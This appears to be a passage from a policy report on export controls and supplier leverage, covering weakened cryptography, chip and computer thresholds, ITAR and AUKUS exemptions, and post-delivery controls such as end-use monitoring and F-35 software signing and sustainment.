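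But the weak option was still in the software. American websites had supported it so that foreign browsers could connect, and many administrators never turned it off. In March 2015, researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker on the same network as the victim, for example in a café, could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key. A correctly written browser would have rejected a key it had not requested, but Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones accepted it. The attacker then had to break the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many websites kept the same key for days or longer, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

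When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of secure websites with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable. One of them was the public site of the National Security Agency, the American intelligence agency that had wanted the weak keys.

Logjam, which an overlapping group disclosed in May 2015, was worse in one respect because the fault was in the shared protocol itself. It affected a different way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie–Hellman. The website's signature did not cover the strength of encryption the two sides had chosen, so the browser could not detect that an attacker had lowered it. After a week of calculations for one widely used 512-bit number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Of the million most popular domains, 8.4% were vulnerable at first.

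Both attacks required old software and an attacker in the right position, and browser makers released fixes within weeks or months. Still, the episode is strong evidence against weakening anything that the supplier's own users must interoperate with, because the supplier cannot remove the weak mode from millions of computers it does not run, even after repealing the rule.

### Releasing the older generation

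A supplier can sell an older model instead of building a weaker version for export. The partner gets a standard product with a service record, and the supplier knows how far ahead it remains. This was roughly American policy on chips for China for decades. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described it as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022), he said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where the lead had to be as large as possible. The United States issued the October 2022 chip rule within weeks.

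In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly relaxed the controls. It replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse to license chips such as Nvidia's H200 for China with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must this time meet two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is just above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names.

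The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip when the rule appeared. According to the National Law Review, its successor, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, and the later B300 about 54,000. A Chinese company would therefore need 2.3 H200s to match the processing performance of one B200, or 3.4 to match a B300. The weakness of this method is that a customer with enough money can buy more of the older chips, although they are less efficient and the buyer must spend more on electricity and networking. BIS tried to address this by limiting quantity. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

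The 21,000 limit is also fixed until someone changes it. A true sliding scale would release the B200 once its successors had been on sale for a set time. A fixed limit gives the supplier more control, but the partner cannot plan for future releases, and each one requires a new political decision.

### One product with functions switched off

Making a single product and disabling part of it for some customers is cheaper than making two. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, worked this way in the 1990s. Its satellites broadcast one signal for everyone and another for the military. The Defense Department added an error, called selective availability, to the public signal, which limited civil receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Military receivers had the keys to remove the error.

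Engineers found a way to correct the error that the United States deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. A receiver at a known location can work out how far the signal is off and broadcast the correction to nearby receivers, making them accurate to within about ten metres. The US Coast Guard itself ran such a service for ships. The restriction also hurt American troops in the Gulf War of 1990–91, who had too few military receivers and carried civilian ones, so the Defense Department switched the error off. President Clinton ended it permanently in May 2000.

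The other typical failure is that somebody restores a capability the manufacturer has switched off. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that ran at half speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Suppliers of military hardware rely on sealed components to prevent this. AI companies have an advantage because they can keep the full product on their own computers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, which are one model with different safeguards.

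### Moving the line: computers in the 1990s

All of these lines become outdated. The fullest record of a government trying to keep one current comes from American controls on high-performance computers, which rated machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a predecessor of TPP. In 1994 officials raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced a new system that sorted countries into four groups, and it took effect in January 1996.

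Tier 1 countries, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, could buy computers of any speed without a licence. Tier 2 included South Korea and most of Latin America and South-East Asia. Tier 3 covered about fifty countries that worried American officials, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and its speed limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civil. Tier 4, made up of Iran, Iraq, North Korea and four others, faced a near-total embargo.

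| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3, military buyers | Tier 3, civil buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers in Tier 3 rose 95-fold in just over six years, doubling about every eleven months on average. Nearly all of the increase came after July 1999. Before that, the limits had not changed for more than three years, while ordinary computers caught up with them. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop by boasting that the government classed it as a supercomputer.

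The long pause had a political cause. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear-weapons laboratories. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military or civil, and a Russian institute could be both. Congress responded in 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The law also required the President to justify each change in that level to Congress and then wait 180 days, a long time in the computer market. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

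The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, examined the system several times and was never satisfied. In 1998 it found that the administration had based its 1995 decision on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main claim, that these computers would soon be too widespread to control. It also found that nobody had analysed how countries of concern might use the faster machines militarily. The GAO argued that foreign availability has to be shown. Computers widely sold by American, Japanese and European companies are not available to China if all those governments restrict them.

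In December 2000 the GAO made a more basic criticism, calling the system ineffective because anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that performed like a much faster machine. A limit on each machine therefore no longer controlled what a country could compute. The GAO also called MTOPS an outdated measure. Yet when the administration raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the GAO objected in 2002 that the change would let countries of concern buy machines they had found difficult to build.

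These two criticisms are more compatible than they seem. Clusters worked well for problems that split into independent parts and badly for those whose parts must constantly exchange data, so a single fast machine was still useful for some work. But a control based on this difference needs to measure the connections between machines, which neither MTOPS nor TPP does. The November 2026 chip rule partly compensates by adding up the TPP that a data centre makes available to companies from China and other restricted countries.

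### When an item stops being a weapon

Officials can move a numerical threshold by changing the number, but much of the US Munitions List has no such threshold because it covers whatever was designed for military use. The State Department has been taking items off the list one group at a time. A 2025 amendment to its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* removed items that "no longer warrant inclusion" and added others. An interim rule from the State Department (2026) removes silencers for non-automatic firearms, effective 20 November.

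On 1 October 2026 the Department proposed a more general test for when a modified item is no longer a weapon. The owner would have to remove every feature "peculiarly responsible" for the item's place on the list. Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the Department's two examples. A helicopter built to fire munitions stays on the list even if its owner removes the weapons and uses it only to fight forest fires, because its airframe is still built to carry munitions and withstand their launch. A missile-launching vehicle comes off the list once its weapons, mission systems and armour are gone, provided that the remaining chassis is also common to versions that never launched anything. A Defense Department certificate that an item has been demilitarised would not be enough to take it off the list.

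The exporter has to consider what the designers intended as well as what the object can now do. This prevents exporters from evading the rules by selling a weapon with a few parts missing that the buyer can replace, the physical equivalent of switching off a function. It also burdens harmless uses. A firefighting company gains no military benefit from a stronger airframe, but it would still have to comply with arms-export rules. The State Department is more lenient when military equipment is added to a civil aircraft. In August 2026 it removed from the list certain civil aircraft that had been fitted with equipment to protect them from attack. It evidently regarded the equipment, but not the aircraft, as military.

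The proposal also loosens the rules for components, which are currently covered by the munitions list if they are "specially designed" for a weapon on it. Legal 500 gives the example of a component developed for an electronic system under the more lenient Commerce rules, which becomes a munition when someone fits it, unchanged, to a submarine system years later. The proposal would keep it under the Commerce rules if it was not on the munitions list during its first year after development. Common parts such as knobs, tyres, fuses and passenger seats would be exempt from the catch-all clauses. Separate changes would also exempt most radar altimeters and many submarine components.

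The Department has asked the public for help with the rest of the list. According to Mondaq (2026), it wants to know which items are in normal commercial use, which have or may soon have civil applications, and which are so widely available abroad that they no longer give "a critical military or intelligence advantage". It also asks whether performance levels could replace "specially designed" as a test. Exporters would find performance levels easier to apply, but the same problems would arise as with the missile and chip thresholds. Companies would design products to fall just below the number, and officials would need to revise it.

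Most answers on foreign availability will come from companies that want to sell, and the GAO's experience suggests that the Department should ask for evidence of actual sales to the countries in question. An item that leaves the munitions list remains controlled, because it moves to the Commerce Department's list, where it may still need a licence, though exceptions are more common (National Law Review, 2026).

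Comments on the proposal were due by 30 November 2026, and the National Law Review's rough estimate for a final rule is late 2027 to 2028. A supplier can take its time over releasing an item, since the worst result is some lost sales. Tightening is usually much faster, because customers can buy what a new restriction covers until it takes effect. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* of October 2023, BIS explained that it had imposed the 2022 chip controls with so little warning because six months' notice, though helpful to companies trying to comply, would also have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile.

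## The AUKUS defence-trade exemption and its excluded list

The AUKUS exemption, section 126.7 of the ITAR, covers military goods, technical data and services, whether classified or unclassified. The transfer does not have to serve an AUKUS project. Perkins Coie describes the exemption as covering most commercial defence trade among the three countries. Excluded items are listed in a supplement to the same part of the regulations.

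AUKUS has two parts. Pillar I is the plan to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II is joint work on other technologies, such as hypersonic weapons. The excluded list restricts parts of both.

### From statute to final rule

Britain and Australia already had defence trade treaties with the United States, and these remain in force as a separate route. They cover less than they used to because, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), reforms begun under President Obama moved some articles to the Commerce Department's control.

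In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered the State Department to grant Britain and Australia the new exemption once it had found their export controls comparable to American ones. In April 2024 the Department updated Congress on its progress but did not certify either country (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). It proposed a rule on 1 May. *AUKUS*, a British government guidance page, dates the American approval to 16 August, and the interim rule took effect on 1 September. Both countries created matching exemptions for trade with the United States.

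The State Department issued the final rule on 30 December 2025. It had made most of its cuts to the excluded list sixteen months earlier, between the proposal and the interim rule. The final rule changed who can use the exemption and where, but it did not make a wider range of items eligible, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to send a British company the flight-control system for a military drone, together with its source code. The American company has to check four things itself.

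The exemption's first condition is that every party to the transaction must be eligible. The American company must be registered with the State Department and eligible to receive licences. The British company must be an Authorised User, meaning that it has applied through its own government, signed a set of compliance terms and passed vetting by both governments. One commenter called the second round of vetting counterproductive, but the State Department replied that approval by both governments makes the check comprehensive. Anyone else with access to the item must also qualify, which often includes the freight forwarder. National government departments in Britain and Australia qualify automatically under the final rule.

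The transfer must also go to, or stay within, the physical territory of the three countries. Data on a server in Sydney meets this condition if the sender and recipient are both eligible.

Next, the company checks the flight-control system against the excluded list. The system should pass, because the Department removed drone flight controls from the missile entry in August 2024, but the company still has to check that no other entry covers it.

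Finally, the exporter checks the value of the transfer, because American law requires the State Department to notify Congress of arms exports above set amounts, and a transfer above those amounts needs a licence. Exporters apply the limit to each shipment rather than to the whole contract. They must value even a conversation that conveys technical data, and the Department lets them choose the formula. "Significant military equipment", a category that covers the more sensitive weapons, cannot be made abroad without a licence, whatever the value.

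Several commenters argued that Congress could not have meant to keep the notification requirement for trade it had just exempted. The Department concluded that the requirement still applied, because Congress had waived one notification law for these transfers but not the other.

If the export passes all four checks, the American company can ship the goods. It must tell the British company that they remain under American export law, and keep records. The British company does not have to sign the usual certificate promising not to pass the equipment on, because its enrolment terms already include that promise.

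A separate exemption lets British or Australian dual nationals receive classified items if they work for an eligible organisation and hold a security clearance equivalent to the American "secret" level. The exemption applies even to people born in a country under an American arms embargo, and the excluded list does not limit it. An employee with neither British nor Australian citizenship needs separate American permission to see classified data.

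### When the British company wants to send it on

If the British company later wants to sell the drone to Poland, it needs American consent. The original exporter, the manufacturer or the British company can apply. American law bars the State Department from issuing export licences to foreigners, so if the British company applies, it files a different kind of request, which the faster deadlines for AUKUS licences do not cover. The British government may also require a licence.

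Companies objected that a British licence should have been enough for onward transfers, because the law had required Britain and Australia to have export controls comparable to American ones. The State Department answered that comparable controls protect technology against illicit transfer, whereas the decision to arm a third country depends on each government's own foreign policy. It added that if it gave up control over onward transfers, the law would force it to expand the excluded list substantially, to stop American technology from leaving Britain and Australia without a licence.

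The short excluded list therefore depends on the re-export rule. A supplier can share more with a partner when it can still veto re-exports, so a partner that wants freedom to re-export should expect a longer excluded list.

The exemption can also restrict a partner's own exports. If an American engineer helps a British company under the exemption, whatever the company designs, tests or repairs with that help comes under the ITAR, including its re-export rules. An older, narrower authorisation for Americans working abroad does not have this effect, and the Department lets companies choose between the two. A British company that hopes to export a new product widely may reasonably choose the narrower one, or avoid American help altogether.

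The final rule relaxed the territorial limit in one case. Contractors can now take equipment to the three countries' armed forces overseas without a new licence if they are under contract and are embedded with those forces or operate alongside them. The equipment must be for on-site support or returning from it, and it still cannot be on the excluded list.

### What the list excludes

The list has 28 entries. Each cites the relevant paragraphs of the US Munitions List and describes the items in them that the exemption does not cover. An exporter has to find every entry that cites its item's paragraph and read each description.

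The State Department illustrated this with a classified radio part. Five entries on the excluded list mention the paragraph that covers the part. Three do not apply because the part has no missile designation or anti-tamper features and was not designed for a cluster munition. If the part was specially designed for a certain kind of classified radio, the fourth entry excludes it, and the exporter can apply for a licence without reading the fifth.

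Commenters asked the Department to publish its reason for each entry, and it refused. It said only that the law requires some entries and that others are based on policy assessments still under internal discussion. However, its answers to individual comments explain several of the entries.

The missile entry is the broadest. It covers items in sixteen categories of the munitions list that are marked there as falling under the Missile Technology Control Regime, whether or not they are classified. The law requires an exclusion for rocket technology, and the Department made it broader than the law requires so that exporters would not have to judge what counts as "for use in rocket systems". It left most jet engines, which generally do not power rockets, out of the exclusion. The Commerce Department, by contrast, requires no licence to export many of the missile-related items it controls to Britain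 or Australia.

Anti-tamper features protect equipment from people who try to take it apart to learn how it works. The list excludes features developed under a Defense Department protection plan from the exemption, but this applies only before they are installed. A radar with these features installed can therefore go to Britain without a licence if nothing else excludes it, but the features cannot be sent separately without one. Presumably a loose part, or its drawings, would show an engineer how to defeat the protection.

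The counter-space entry covers classified directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, that are specially designed for operations against satellites. A commenter wanted it removed to help the three countries' space commands work together. The Department kept the entry, citing national security.

Eight entries deal with military electronics, and most cover only classified equipment. One, for certain naval acoustic systems, covers unclassified equipment too. Others cover certain electronic countermeasures and intelligence-gathering systems, some of which use data from the National Security Agency. A separate entry covers classified encryption devices. Commenters pointed out that allies already share some of this encryption, but the Department said that even shared systems need close control over who receives them.

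Naval nuclear propulsion is on the excluded list because the Atomic Energy Act allows its transfer only under a mutual defence agreement. An ITAR exemption could not have replaced that agreement, though one commenter said that excluding naval nuclear propulsion might defeat "the whole purpose of AUKUS".

The list also has a related entry on how to design and build crewed submarines, although commenters noted that the arms export law does not require it. One estimated that, if the entry stayed, the planned transfers of submarine-building skills would need about 200 manufacturing licence agreements. The Department accepted that this knowledge was critical to Pillar I, but kept the entry and extended it to design methods and engineering analysis. This fits the broader distinction between selling equipment and teaching a partner to make it. The list has a similar entry for the know-how needed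 to manufacture missiles and military engines.

Other entries cover cluster munitions, launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, the F-22 fighter and certain chemical and biological agents. An excluded item normally stays excluded when it is part of something larger, so an aircraft with a classified intelligence device on board needs a licence. If a shipment contains separate eligible and excluded items, the exporter can use the exemption for the eligible ones and apply for a licence for the rest.

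Britain and Australia have their own excluded lists, which do not exactly match the American one. Each country based its list on its existing munitions list, and the munitions lists classify equipment differently. Each also has its own legal obligations and wants to be able to update its list without waiting for the others. A company that sends a design back and forth between Britain and the United States therefore has to check it against a different list in each direction. Companies asked for a single table showing all three lists, but the State Department declined.

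### Where military AI software falls

The excluded list has no entry for AI. Under the ITAR, software directly related to a defence article counts as technical data, so a military AI program is generally treated like the equipment it was written for. A program that recognises targets for an eligible armoured vehicle can go to an Authorised User without a licence. A program that guides a long-range rocket would fall under the missile entry even if it were unclassified. For a classified jammer, the exclusion covers only classified software, so an unclassified program for the same device could still qualify for the exemption.

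The draft list would have been much stricter because it excluded certain source code regardless of the equipment it was for. Five commenters objected that partners cannot develop or integrate systems together without source code, and that Canada's exemption had no such limit. The Department deleted the entry and made the change to drone flight controls described above. These were probably the two most useful changes to the list for joint work on autonomous drones.

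The opposite presumption applies to new kinds of system in Category XXI of the munitions list, which holds items that the State Department considers military but that fit no other category. The exemption covers such an item only if the Department states this in its written decision on the item. If the Department placed a novel military AI system in this category, the system would be excluded by default.

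Navigation software can also determine whether an uncrewed underwater vehicle is on the munitions list at all. In September 2026, the State Department narrowed its controls on these vehicles, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). A vehicle of up to 8,000 pounds (about 3.6 tonnes) now stays on the list only if another entry describes it or if its designers gave it navigation abilities beyond following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions. The Department also said it intends to review its controls on autonomous capabilities more generally.

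### What the official figures show

In the final rule, the State Department estimates from three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia that about 18% were for items on the excluded list. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. The rule also reports that more than 700 British and Australian entities had become Authorised Users.

The 18% figure means that the list affects a substantial minority of the licence requests that still reach the Department, but it does not measure the list's share of all defence trade, because companies that use the exemption do not request a licence. Suppose there are 1,000 transfers, of which 100 involve excluded items. If companies send 450 of the others under the exemption, 550 licence requests remain, and the 100 transfers of excluded items make up 18% of those requests but only 10% of the trade. As more companies use the exemption,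 the percentage of requests involving excluded items will rise even if the list stays the same. The Department did not say which three months it examined, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Some of the other 82% of requests may still have needed a licence, because the company had not enrolled or the value was above the limit for notifying Congress. The percentage also gives every request equal weight, whether it covers a box of spare parts or a submarine design. It leaves out projects that companies abandoned because of the list, as well as sales between governments, which follow separate rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that some sensitive AUKUS items may be available only through such sales.

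The average of 16.6 days is well within the Department's legal deadlines for these countries, which are 30 days for exports connected with an agreement between governments and 45 days for others. The Department has to meet the 30-day deadline only where practicable, and neither deadline applies to exports that require notice to Congress. Its general target for export licences is 60 days, so Britain and Australia get faster service even for excluded items. But an average can hide a few very slow cases, and this one leaves out the time companies spend preparing an application. The Department did not report how many of the requests it refused or approved with conditions.

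Enrolment shows that companies are interested, but a company can enrol and never use the exemption. The number and value of transfers made under it would be a better measure, although the final rule does not give them.

### Industry's objections and the promised review

Many companies wanted a shorter list. Before the interim rule, the Department agreed to remove exclusions for some classified manufacturing know-how in electronics and for certain night-vision technology, besides the source-code entry. But it refused to exempt the F-35 fighter programme, which the Pentagon already supervises closely, because it regards licensing as part of that supervision. In the final rule, it rejected the further requests to narrow entries.

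Companies also asked the Department to confirm whether particular items were on the list. It declined, saying that exporters were best placed to decide. It will interpret the wording of an entry on request but will not apply it to a specific product. This makes the exemption less useful to cautious companies, which can apply for a licence and wait two or three weeks if they are unsure about an item.

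The Department was more flexible about enrolment, which one commenter called burdensome, lengthy and inconsistent across the three countries. It revised the Authorised User terms to match existing ITAR rules on disclosing violations. Exporters still have to check the list of users for removals, and the Department said it was considering ways to make the list easier to search.

In 2024 the Department promised to review the excluded list every year for the first five years and periodically after that. When companies pressed for changes in the next round of comments, it repeated the promise but declined to open a new comment period on the list. Two of those commenters had called the list burdensome without naming a specific entry, which gave the Department little to act on. The Department agreed to publish any change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but a review can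 end without any change or public explanation.

As of November 2026, law firms and the trade press had reported no amendment to the excluded list. A 90-day State Department overhaul of the ITAR between July and October produced twelve regulatory actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. Thomas DiNanno, the official in charge, will next examine how the United States applies its missile-technology export policy. That could narrow the list's missile entry, although the law fixes part of that entry.

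The list can also shrink without an amendment, because its entries refer to paragraphs of the munitions list. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026), the Department proposed in October 2026 to replace a catch-all paragraph on submarine parts with specific categories. Several entries on the excluded list refer to that paragraph. Parts removed from it and not covered by another paragraph would no longer need a State Department licence. The proposal would also label certain naval nuclear propulsion items as significant military equipment. Exporters of these items might then need a signed promise from the buyer not to pass them on, according to Legal 500's *ITAR Reform In 2026* (2026).

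### Canada and the other allies

Canada has an older exemption, in section 126.5 of the ITAR, based on a different part of American law. It covers only certain unclassified articles. Recipients must be federal or provincial authorities, or people and companies registered with the Canadian government, so a Canadian company does not need to join the AUKUS list of users.

| | Britain and Australia | Canada |
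|---|---|---|
| Unclassified items | Eligible unless on the excluded list | Certain items only |
| Classified items | Eligible unless on the excluded list | Not eligible |
| Private recipients | Authorised Users | Canadian-registered persons |
| Signed promise not to pass items on | Part of enrolment | Assurance from the Canadian government |
| Faster licensing for other exports | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the Canadian exemption, the AUKUS exemption lets Britain and Australia receive classified equipment without a licence, but it also requires companies to go through an enrolment process that Canadian companies avoid. Commenters asked the State Department to bring Canada into the AUKUS exemption or to rewrite the Canadian one to match. The State Department declined both requests because Congress had written the AUKUS law for Britain and Australia and attached conditions that do not apply to Canada.

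The same law excludes other close allies, such as Japan and New Zealand, from the exemption. It restricts the State Department's power to exempt whole countries from arms licensing, and Congress lifted that restriction for Britain and Australia in the 2024 act. Another ally that adopted equally strict export controls would still have no right to the exemption, and would probably have to persuade both Congress and the State Department to get the same terms.

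The 2026 overhaul may give some of them a more limited alternative. The Department plans a general licence that would approve in advance shipments of specified military items to a small group of "highly trusted" foreign governments, ExecutiveGov reports. The announcement did not name the governments. As described, the licence covers deliveries to governments, so it would be less useful than the AUKUS exemption to companies in different countries that want to develop a weapon together.

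## Keeping control of military equipment and software after delivery

Once a missile or aircraft has reached a partner, the United States has five main ways to limit what the partner does with it. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are written promises, inspections, tamper-resistant parts, withheld source code, and the partner's need for American updates and spare parts. Promises and inspections deter a partner only if the United States is willing to punish a breach. The other three can make a breach impractical even when nobody is checking.

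### Written promises

When the US government sells arms to another government, the buyer signs a letter promising to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure and not pass them on without permission. If no agreement specifies the purposes, those listed in American law apply, including internal security and legitimate self-defence. If the President or Congress determines that a buyer has substantially broken its terms, the buyer cannot receive further transfers until the President accepts that the violation has stopped and will not recur.

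Officials rarely go that far. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Many of the 158 may have been trivial, but the State Department could not show that it had checked most of them against the legal tests for reporting. While the 12 incidents that GAO examined closely were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the partners involved.

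Vague wording can also make a promise hard to enforce. In one of the 12 cases, a partner was suspected of misusing an aircraft, but the State Department found no violation because the sale letter had not clearly defined the limits. In another case, the department confirmed an unauthorised transfer, paused security assistance to the partner and redirected millions of dollars intended for it. Penalties are probably easiest to impose on partners that receive aid, because the supplier can withhold aid without losing a sale.

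### Inspections

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales, in which the foreign buyer deals directly with an American company. Officials may check the buyer before they approve a licence, between approval and shipment, or after delivery. They want to know whether the buyer exists, whether it ordered the goods and whether it can store them safely. A watch list of about 295,000 entities helps them decide which applications to look into.

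The latest figures, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, come from *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the State Department's annual report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The earlier share of unfavourable results comes from *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, the firm's summary of the previous year's report.

| Blue Lantern | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
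|---|---|---|
| Checks begun | 292 | More than 390 |
| Countries | 70 | 82 |
| Cases closed | 341 | More than 350 |
| Share unfavourable | More than a third | 27% |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Could not confirm order or receipt | 10 | 20 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The most common cause of an unfavourable result in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, followed by unfavourable information about a foreign party, so such a result does not mean that weapons have been diverted. Nor is the 27% an estimate for defence exports as a whole, because the watch list steers officials towards doubtful buyers. After an unfavourable result, officials usually refuse or return the application, or remove the suspect party from it, so much of Blue Lantern's value comes from screening buyers before anything is shipped.

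Golden Sentry, the Defense Department's monitoring programme, covers sales between governments. Staff at American embassies must make at least one routine check each quarter, which they do in the course of other work. During one visit, an official noticed markings suggesting that the partner had given American-supplied vehicles to an unauthorised unit. More sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, get enhanced monitoring. Every year officials inspect the storage site and count these items by serial number. One inspector told GAO that he always checks the seals on missile containers and, if one is broken, examines the missile for tampering.

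GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect misuse. An inspector who counts the missiles in a storehouse learns how many are left, but not how the partner used the others. Fighting or the partner's restrictions on access sometimes keep inspectors from reaching the storehouse. Since 2022, Defense Department rules have let partners in hostile environments count their own stock and report the result.

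Even when inspectors find a problem, they may not report it. The State Department has never defined which incidents it wants reported. A defence official told GAO that staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices because doing so could disrupt relations with the partner. Follow-up is also weak. Of 53 open investigations, 23 concerned incidents the State Department had known about for more than three years. In another case, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on record. The case was marked closed in 2024, although the official responsible said he had not investigated it.

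War makes this monitoring harder. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined how well the Pentagon tracked its most sensitive exports to Israel. Noury (2025) reported that the Pentagon had records for 69% of these items before the Gaza war but only 44% in November 2024. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. According to The Intercept (2025), early reviews in Ukraine found similar gaps, but monitoring improved markedly after the United States added staff and expanded its enhanced checks, which suggests that more money and staff can fix part of the problem.

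### Sealed parts and secret code

The F-35, an American stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, shows how a supplier can build control into the equipment. Many of its electronic components come in sealed boxes, which operators must send to designated facilities for repair. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, point out that operators therefore have no one at home who knows how to repair them. Sealing a part protects its design and makes the partner dependent on the supplier's workshops. The AUKUS excluded list requires a licence for certain anti-tamper features shipped on their own, which helps protect the sealing methods too.

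Sealing part of an F-35 does little to hide the rest of it. The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) argues that a rival that captured one would learn most from its shape, coatings, sensors and engine. This helps explain the costly efforts to recover a British F-35 that crashed into the Mediterranean in 2021 and an American one lost in the South China Sea in early 2022.

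Software is easier to protect. A supplier can deliver a working program without its source code and set up the aircraft to run only versions the supplier has approved. The supplier digitally signs each approved version with a secret key, and the aircraft checks the signature before running the program. Changing even one line makes the signature invalid. The F-35's exact arrangements are classified, but The Aviationist considers it reasonable to assume that they follow this standard practice.

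In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone, meaning that its owner could remove the manufacturer's software restrictions. He declined to explain. The Aviationist replied that to do this, a partner country would probably need the signing keys, the tools for building and testing the software, and the network that distributes it. Without these, engineers might work out how the code behaves, but they could not safely change it and fly the aircraft with the modified code.

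### What F-35 partners may change

Partners have the most freedom over mission data files, which list the threats an F-35 can expect in an area and how to counter them. Without current files, the aircraft is easier to detect and shoot down. According to Air Force Reserve Command, partner countries could not create these files themselves in 2016. The US Air Force set up laboratories for them in Florida that year, and Italy has since completed a file there on its own, as Aronson reported in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*.

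That independence has limits. Partners pay the full cost of the laboratories but may not run independent tests outside the continental United States, according to the US Air Force page *F-35 PSC*, from the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing. Only American citizens may perform certain functions. The laboratory for Britain, Australia and Canada has 40 British and 20 Australian military staff working with 30 Americans. The one for Italy and Norway has 15 people from those countries and 35 Americans. Another laboratory, with 40 American staff, supports all the other countries. In May 2026 a new American squadron took over this work, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026).

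The F-35 depends on a logistics network to handle maintenance records, order parts, update software and load mission data. This network, called ALIS, is now being replaced by ODIN. An Italian commander told The Aviationist in 2019 that partners would soon be able to choose some of the information they sent through it. Israel negotiated much wider freedom than any other operator.

| Part of the system | Most partners | Israel |
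|---|---|---|
| Onboard software | Use what the supplier approves | May add its own software suites |
| Mission data | Develop it in American laboratories | Also listed as a user of the laboratories |
| Logistics network | Must use it, but can withhold some data | May operate outside it |
| Major maintenance | At designated facilities | May do its own |
| Spare parts | From the shared supply chain | Still needs outside suppliers |

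Israel's terms show that the usual restrictions are a policy choice as well as an engineering necessity. But even Israel cannot keep the aircraft flying indefinitely with only what it makes at home.

### The "kill switch" claims of 2025

In March 2025, newspapers in several European countries asked whether the United States could remotely disable an ally's F-35s. The Pentagon office that runs the programme answered, "There is no kill switch", as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Belgian chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss government said nobody could block its aircraft electronically and that it needed no consent to use them in its own defence. However, The Defense Post quoted a spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt, who called the switch "more than just a rumor" but did not elaborate.

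Trevithick and Rogoway found no evidence that the F-35 has a kill switch and argued that the United States doesn't need one, because a fleet cut off from American support would soon become unusable. Even American forces have struggled to get enough spare parts for their F-35s in peacetime. The Aviationist agrees that the aircraft depends on American support but expects a slower decline, in which it still flies but becomes less effective against modern threats.

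A partner that could keep its F-35s fighting for three months without American help is in a much better position than one that could do so for a week. How long a fleet would last depends partly on the partner's stock of parts and on how hard it flies the aircraft. There is no real case to learn from, because Turkey, the only country the United States has expelled from the programme, never had F-35s in service.

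### Turkey's removal

Turkey became an F-35 development partner in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the F-35's components. In 2017, after years of failed talks with Western suppliers, Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. To change Turkey's mind, the United States approved a possible $3.5 billion sale of Patriot air defence systems in December 2018. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) mentions several offers to move Turkey to the front of the line for them.

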